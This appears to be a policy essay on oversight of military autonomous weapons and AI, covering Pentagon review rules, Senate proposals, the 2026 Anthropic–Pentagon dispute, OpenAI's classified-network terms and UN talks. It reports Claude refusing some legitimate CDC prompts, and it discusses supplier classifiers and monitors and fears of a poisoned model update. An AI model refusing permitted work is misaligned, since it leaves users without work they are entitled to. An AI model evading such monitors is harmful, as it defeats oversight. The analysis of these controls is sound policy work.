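In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There appears to be no public count of how many weapons have gone through senior review, how many failed, or how often a deputy secretary has granted a waiver. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

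It is also unclear whether the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports of one but also no direct denial. A few weeks earlier, a Pentagon official had come close to denying it, telling Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", as NDTV reported. That statement covers only what the technologies do at present, so it does not exclude a weapon that has passed the reviews but is not yet in use.

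Congress has passed laws that give it better access to information about autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2025 requires reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires those reports to cover legal reviews as well. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the 2026 provision, which requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

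The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the provision does not require anyone to publish it. Thirty days is also long enough that a campaign as short as the American strikes on Iran could be mostly over before Congress learned that an unreviewed weapon was being used.

The reporting duty also covers only waivers. If a service classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, the weapon needs no waiver, so the service has nothing to report under this provision. Because the provision applies to "any successor directive", the Pentagon cannot escape the duty by renaming its policy. But if a new directive abolished the senior reviews, there would be no waivers to report.

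### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 as part of a wider programme to speed up military AI. It argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and slowed adoption while competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also demands rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. Officials could cite it to support looser or stricter reviews, depending on which barriers they considered unnecessary.

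The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. An unpublished revision may exist, as one does for the targeting doctrine, whose latest public edition dates from 2018.

NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, a general policy for governing AI in national security systems, and standard methods for testing such systems. The general policy could cover some of the cyber tools and targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. None of these measures creates an outside inspector. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not external regulators, accountable for AI.

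Reviewing the directive every year would be clearly better than leaving ten years between public versions, as happened before, but it would also give each administration a regular opportunity to relax it. Other documents from 2026 suggest that the Pentagon wants fewer delays. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the January order on supplier contracts implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying exclusively on AI would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

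The case for speed is strongest in defence against drones, where a commander may lose people while waiting for an approved weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on approving counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals while others complete the paperwork. Commanders should consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon.

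Many of these weapons would probably qualify for the directive's defensive exemptions, so the faster procedure would be the main check on them. Much of that procedure is sensible, because two services gain little from testing the same jammer twice and an unanswered request leaves a base undefended. But the memo makes refusal harder than approval. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, while ExecutiveGov's account mentions no such requirement for an official who approves one. Hegseth later issued a corrected version, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), so some details may have changed.

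### The Senate committee's rules

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put its main requirements into law. The committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June 2026. Most of the relevant language came from two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. As the Arms Control Association describes the text, it would keep the present review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would add that a system must:

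- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or end its operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control;
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target-selection data and logic;
- comply with international law, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

An inspector could check most of these requirements more easily than the phrase they explain, because a test can show whether a stop command works. Drones that have to work under jamming could have trouble meeting the supervision requirement. Such a drone might satisfy the rule on ending an operation by stopping automatically at the edge of its area, but nobody can supervise it while the link is down.

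The records of targeting logic could be the most useful addition, because they might show why the software offered an operator a particular target, which Gubrud and Altmann's attack records would not. For a vision model, however, the "logic" may be only a score and a category, with no reason a person could assess. The Pentagon would also keep these records itself.

The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are usually more common than disasters. If a drone wrongly locks on to a civilian vehicle once in 1,000 flights and operators stop all but one in 50 of those attacks, the repository should contain about ten wrong locks after 10,000 flights, with an 82 per cent chance that no civilian vehicle has been hit. The repository works only if crews report their mistakes, which they may not do if they expect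 punishment.

The draft contains one outright ban, on using AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a rule in 2023. The ban does not cover nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also restrict. A person would have to give the order, but a program could still recommend which cities or bases to destroy, and a president with a few minutes to decide might accept the recommendation without reaching an independent judgment.

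The committee's draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It would also establish a military command for robotic and autonomous systems.

National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported in October that only the Senate version of the bill, not the House one, provided for a new command, and that negotiators had not settled the final act. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that on 30 November the officials planning the command still recognized that Congress might not legislate. They wrote that the defense secretary could then delegate his existing authorities. Congress could also drop the command but keep the bill's rules on supervision, records and nuclear weapons.

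If Congress passes the rules, the Senate text would give much of the work of applying them to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Under the existing directive, the services conduct tests, while the director's office sets standards, approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and evaluates the results. The cut would therefore be more likely to reduce outside scrutiny of the tests than to reduce their number.

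### Legal reviews in other countries

Legal reviews of new weapons are much more common than senior approvals like those in the United States. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the rule on "reasonable precautions", requires its parties to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its directive requires legal reviews anyway.

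The treaty duty is broader than the directive in that it covers any new "method of warfare", which could include a new way of choosing targets with software, even if the software is not a weapon. States have often interpreted the duty more narrowly, and many targeting tools are not reviewed. Article 36 also leaves the procedure to each state and does not require outside reviewers, publication of the results or notice to other parties.

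AI makes the lawyers' task harder. A lawyer can judge a poisoned bullet from its design, but the lawfulness of a self-targeting drone depends heavily on where people use it, what they tell it to attack and how often it confuses civilian objects with military ones. The lawyer therefore needs error rates from the testers. Software updates also cause a problem, because the treaty covers "new" weapons but does not specify when an update makes a weapon new. The American directive is clearer because it requires legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases. The ten-day target for counter-drone weapons may be reasonable if good test data exist at the start, but it would leave little time to ask for missing data.

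Britain, a party to the Protocol, assigns its reviews to military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence. They advise at several stages of a purchase, and the ministry does not normally publish their conclusions. A separate rulebook from 2024, Joint Service Publication 936, governs AI throughout defence, so it also applies to software that ranks targets without firing at them. It makes a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for the use of AI there.

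The British rulebook covers more kinds of system than the American directive, but the directive specifies more precisely who must approve an autonomous weapon and what they must verify. In both countries, the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

### Access to secrets without independence

Unlike the inspectors in earlier proposals, internal reviewers can read a weapon's code, compare its target list with the unit's orders, repeat a failed trial the next day and stop a project before anyone builds the weapon. Nobody has to negotiate how much they may see, so the trade-off between transparency and security largely disappears. Like any buyer of weapons, the reviewers also have good reason to catch faults that endanger their own troops.

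Their incentives are weaker when a rule would stop the military from doing something it wants to do. The officials who approve autonomous weapons serve under a defense secretary who has made rapid adoption a priority. One of them, the under secretary for research and engineering, also oversees research priorities for autonomy and standards for developmental testing. Only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces can join the working group that advises the reviewers. The deputy secretary who grants waivers works in the same department. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and these officials decide what is acceptable.

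The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could concentrate these roles further. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027 and to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Senate version of the command would have its own budget line and the authority to conduct operational tests. Combining the roles would shorten the time between a complaint from the front and a corrected drone, which is an advantage against an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks. But the people responsible for fielding drones quickly would also judge whether the drones were ready. The case for a separate, well-funded testing office grows stronger as the command gains power, but the proposed cut would weaken that office.

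GAO's audit shows that outsiders can examine secret projects without making them public. GAO, which answers to Congress, published the number of projects with unclear monitoring plans without identifying weaknesses an enemy could exploit. But the published findings rest heavily on what ten officials chose to report, and GAO can only recommend changes. A stronger audit would let GAO staff draw a random sample of approved updates, see the test records and check whether each service was right to treat the updates as minor. Congress could order this for American weapons without an agreement with another country.

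Foreign governments would still have little reason to rely on the results. A Chinese official cannot read the Pentagon's waivers or question its testers, and an American official has the same problem with Chinese weapons. Each government may follow its own rules honestly and still be unable to convince the other. The records that the Senate committee wants would help only if the Pentagon had an outside body hold their hashes from the beginning.

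## A case study: limits set by AI suppliers and the United States dispute of 2026

Companies that sell AI models to armed forces are outside the chain of command, but they write some of the rules for how those forces may use their products. They could therefore act as monitors. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disputed two such rules, and the court records show in unusual detail what a supplier can see and control on a classified network.

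### The order to allow any lawful use

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the background. Defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began to use Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

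In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy memo, which is described in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, a legal analysis of the dispute (Tillipman, 2026). He gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to include "any lawful use" language in every contract through which it buys AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

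The contract language removes a supplier's written prohibitions. Tillipman reads the demand for unconstrained models as also covering technical limits, such as the refusals a developer trains into a model and the filters it runs around the model. Hegseth's justification was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not do what its developers intend.

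Under "any lawful use", a supplier can no longer exclude a lawful use, and the government is the first judge of what is lawful. The Constitution, the law of war and the military's own directives still bind the military.

### Two refusals

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also said that giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose.

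The argument about weapons would weaken if tests showed that a later model was reliable, but the argument about surveillance would probably get stronger as models became more capable, because they could combine scattered data about more people.

The limit on weapons covered only fully autonomous ones, so it did not forbid using Claude to propose targets as long as people approved the strikes. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, Claude was proposing targets through Maven for the American campaign in Iran. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

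The Pentagon's main objection was about authority. President Donald Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the argument more calmly. The institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, argues that officials who answer to the president and the American people must decide how to conduct a war. In its view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

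This argument applies to any supplier. Voters cannot remove a company's directors, who might exclude autonomous weapons one year and something the public wants the next, or drop a limit because it costs them sales. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, but the two sides disagreed over whether refusing to supply a product for some use amounts to making a military decision. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, it still makes the decision, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. But Anthropic was the first company to put a leading model on classified networks, and the Post reported that commanders had come to depend on it. A refusal by the only supplier in place would have had much of the effect of a veto, at least until a replacement arrived.

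The Pentagon also doubted that the software would work when troops needed it. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. He later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer with missiles on the way has good reason not to want to call a company first, even if Anthropic could present this arrangement as flexible.

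Government lawyers also pointed to a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The refusals show that a limit designed for the general public can stop a legitimate government user, though they were apparently not deliberate obstruction.

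Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the product is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth ordered the designation.

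### What Anthropic could see

The government feared that Anthropic could shut Claude off in the middle of a battle, but during the lawsuit it dropped its claim that Anthropic had the access to do so. Once Anthropic had given the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down that copy, or read users' prompts. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a new one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before the Pentagon allowed anyone to use it. These facts come largely from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector work, but the government did not rebut them.

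Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means or directly see whether the Pentagon was following it. Claude Gov contained a program that gave each prompt a risk score, but the program could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

An Anthropic executive once asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a particular operation, and Michael later cited the question as evidence that Anthropic was a risk. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. An outside supplier on a classified network may have few ways to learn about a violation other than a contractor's remark or a press report.

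### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, includes extracts from the contract. It lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argues that its limits are "more enforceable" than Anthropic's because it runs its own safety programs, supplies the model only through the cloud, and involves staff with security clearances.

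| Mechanism | Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Prohibited two uses outright | Permits all lawful purposes, with limits tied to law and Pentagon policy | Somebody has to discover a breach |
| Training the model to refuse | Some | OpenAI will not supply models without safety training | May block lawful requests and miss disguised ones |
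| Classifiers | Recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read | OpenAI runs and updates them | Often cannot tell what a request is for |
| Place of computing | Anthropic handed over the model | Cloud only, not on weapons or other field devices | A cloud model can still choose targets for a weapon |
| Company staff | Answered the Pentagon's questions but could not see prompts | Cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop" | Their powers are not public |
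| Control of updates | The Pentagon tested each new model and decided when to use it | OpenAI can update its classifiers | Whoever can tighten a filter can also disrupt lawful work |

OpenAI has better means of monitoring, but its contract contains more exceptions than its red lines suggest. The red line on autonomous weapons is absolute, yet the contract bars its models from independently directing them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The clause would therefore not apply to a drone that chose its own targets if senior officials approved it and no other law or policy required human control of it.

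OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. This matters because the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive in June. The published extract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Tillipman points out that, without the full agreement, the public cannot judge how such a freeze works.

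The limits on surveillance also depend on wording. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment stating that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also covers personal data that the government buys, which the original terms did not mention. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

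Tillipman objects to the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks a model to trace a foreign agent's contacts, and the answer includes profiles of forty Americans. The Pentagon could argue that nobody intended to watch the Americans, although the effect on them would be much the same as that of intentional surveillance. She also notes that the amendment begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which leaves the government to interpret those laws. She thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's version because it removes the risk that a supplier disables the system during an operation.

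### Testing the technical protections

OpenAI is confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power fully autonomous weapons, because the models may run only in the cloud and such weapons would need them on "edge" devices, the computers on or near the weapon. This is a good argument for drones that must keep working when jamming cuts their link, but a weaker one for drones that stay connected. A model in a data centre could choose a target and send its coordinates to a connected drone, which is how CSIS expects command software to develop. The cloud-only rule would permit this, so a classifier or the contract would have to prevent it.

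Like any automatic review of military requests, classifiers can make errors and lack context. It is also legally unclear which side prevails if a classifier blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety programs, but the published clause allows all lawful purposes. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's memo indicates how the department would answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that the quality of the models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that account, the protection lasts only while the government values the models enough to tolerate the filter.

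Cleared staff can understand a request that a classifier misclassifies, if they are allowed to read it. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement whether they may read requests or stop them. There would be far too many requests for staff to read them all, so they would mostly see those the classifiers flagged.

OpenAI's claim is therefore fair as a description of the design. OpenAI has better means of checking compliance than Anthropic, which had almost none, though Anthropic's prohibition was clear and OpenAI's has larger gaps. But the announcement came at the start of the arrangement and contains no results. An outsider cannot tell how many requests the filters have blocked or whether anyone has overridden them.

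### When the customer breaks the terms

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms. Tillipman doubts this is an adequate remedy. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an "other transaction", a more flexible type of deal outside the usual law on contract disputes, so its remedies are whatever the two sides negotiated. OpenAI has not said which type of contract it has. If the model reaches users through another company's platform, as Claude did through Maven, some of the relevant terms may be in a contract between the two companies.

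Termination also comes too late to prevent a forbidden use, because the government will have already carried out the strike or the search by the time a supplier discovers the use, proves it and withdraws the model. Withdrawal would cut off every permitted use as well. The supplier may not even be able to withdraw the model, since the Post reported that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop using it.

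Competition weakens a supplier's position further. Other companies have since agreed to provide models for classified networks, and under the January order their contracts for AI services should contain the lawful-use language. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be Elon Musk's xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". This was a competitor's guess, not evidence of what xAI signed. A limit that only one company insists on does little to restrain a customer that can switch to another. The GSA, which handles much federal purchasing, has drafted a similar lawful-use clause for civilian departments, so a strict supplier could lose those customers as well.

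### Two designations and two rulings

In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the case about the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The other designation was made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic in that case on 25 September. The D.C. Circuit's decision did not overturn Lin's ruling, because it reviewed only the § 4713 designation.

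| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Need for bad intent | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
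| Lack of advance notice | Violated the Constitution | Excused by urgency |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |

Lin held that the law at issue concerns covert acts such as hacking, not open insistence on a contract term. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Tests on a sample of prompts can miss a narrow change, but this worry applies to every supplier, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was more likely than others to make such a change.

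She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not explained why milder measures, such as no longer buying Claude, would not work. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael's memo called the company an unacceptable threat, but two days after its date he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects.

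Government lawyers drew the opposite conclusion from the same emails, arguing that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Lin did not accept this, but she also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she confirmed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made her temporary order against the government permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

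In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training Claude not to perform certain tasks manipulates the product's design and operation in the plain sense of the word "manipulate". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion as accepting that Anthropic may well have "noble intentions", but for the majority the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

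By then the government had also abandoned its claim in this case that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited earlier instances of Claude refusing government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved them. They excused the lack of advance notice partly because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

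The two laws are worded differently, which explains why the courts could disagree about the definition of a risk. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, as ETV Bharat reports, but held that its own law did not require a bad motive. The wording does not explain the disagreement about free speech, however. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protected the criticism but found no causal connection between it and the designation. Lin's finding seems better supported to the extent that it rests on the officials' own words, since Michael's memo for the designation under § 3252 listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. But a failed contract was plainly also part of the cause, and a court that defers more to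 officials in wartime could treat it as sufficient.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, Krumins and Ligon (2026) write that Henderson, who dissented, thought Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would mean she agreed with the majority on this point, so the sentence is probably missing a "not".

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to do no business at all with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers conceded that this wider order had no legal basis.

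On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, including before all its judges. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Such requests usually fail, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California improve Anthropic's chances.

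### Suppliers as monitors

If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, it creates a problem for suppliers that want to enforce their own limits, because the more effective controls fit the majority's definition of manipulation more closely. Trained refusals and classifiers give a supplier much more power over its product than a written prohibition that nobody can check. OpenAI can update the filters on its system while the Pentagon is using it, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. On this reasoning, OpenAI's arrangement would give a hostile defense secretary better grounds for a designation than Anthropic's did.

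Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared losing functions it considered "contractually authorized and necessary". OpenAI, however, says its contract leaves the safety programs to its own discretion, and a block that the customer agreed to in advance is harder to call manipulation. But the contract also permits all lawful purposes, so the two sides could disagree about what it authorises.

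The dispute also shows what a supplier risks by speaking up. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about working with it, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic's question to a contractor about one operation became part of the case against it. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking "probing questions", but company lawyers now have to weigh her ruling against the one in Washington, and some will probably advise their clients not to ask.

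Suppliers are also weak monitors because they answer to their owners. A company can relax a limit to win a contract, and the public may never see the terms. OpenAI rewrote its limits on surveillance within days, and Altman announced the change by posting an internal memo on social media. Tillipman objects more broadly that contracts like these bind only the parties that sign them, and argues that decisions about surveillance and lethal targeting belong with Congress and the courts.

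A supplier can still build tools for a more independent body to use. Claude Gov already recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic, which wrote the scoring program, could not see the results. An auditor with security clearance, such as the Government Accountability Office, could read them and would not risk losing a customer by reporting something embarrassing. The auditor would need legal access to the classified network, and it would have to interpret the scores carefully, because they are based on Anthropic's criteria for risk and not on what the law forbids.

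## The negotiating record: international bodies that might do the monitoring

An auditor with security clearance could tell Congress whether the Pentagon follows its own rules, but a foreign government would have little reason to believe the auditor. To reassure a rival, a state would need to accept a shared rule and a monitor that neither side controls. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They have agreed on a definition and some principles, but not on a binding rule or on anyone to check compliance.

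### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Members can add a protocol on a new kind of weapon, but they decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that they held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). In 2023 they asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument might be a treaty protocol or a set of guidelines, so governments could work on the rules before deciding whether to make them binding.

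The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that same day that US and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt, but both countries joined the consensus.

The members then had to decide at their Review Conference, held every five years, what to do with the elements. The conference opened on 16 November, and negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 a.m. on 21 November, after the scheduled end. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR, says that countries will "elaborate" an instrument and the expert group will report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. A News adds that the group may recommend what legal form the instrument should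 take, including a binding protocol.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". A mandate to negotiate would have suggested that governments intended to conclude an agreement, probably a treaty. Under the wording they chose, the group could finish in 2028 with voluntary guidelines and still have fulfilled its mandate.

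Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups, which had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, were less pleased. Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how members carry out the existing convention, which is a poor sign for any new system of checks.

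### What the drafts required of people

The group's drafts come closer than any other international text to limiting what people may tell an autonomous weapon to do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from 18 December of that year, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
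- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission settings without a person, including by learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.

The limits on area and duration address Roff and Moyes's fear that one "attack" could come to cover a whole province for two days. But the draft used "should" rather than "must" for these measures and gave no figures for kilometres, hours or attacks, so an inspector could have confirmed that a mission had limits but not that they were tight enough.

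The text became weaker before adoption. On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. He explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Delegates described other cuts at a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil's delegate regretted that the final text no longer referred to reliability, predictability or traceability. France's delegate listed missing elements including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission settings. Austria's delegate blamed last-minute changes by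 "a few delegations" but did not name them.

These are serious losses for monitoring. A duty of traceability could have led states to keep records that inspectors could request. A duty to review modifications could have covered the update that turns a drone with target lock into one that chooses its own targets. The American delegate said the group had simply run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications, and wanted the next mandate to cover the question.

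The adopted text still requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law. According to Italy's delegate, people may exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly. A commander who sets a drone's area and target type before launch could therefore claim to be exercising control, even if nobody watches the attack.

The definition is the group's clearest achievement. In den Bosch said on the day of adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. Anduril's Altius drones, which might be semi-autonomous under the American directive, would probably count as autonomous under the group's definition because they can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The two definitions largely agree on groups of targets, since both treat a weapon as autonomous if it picks its own targets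 from a general class.

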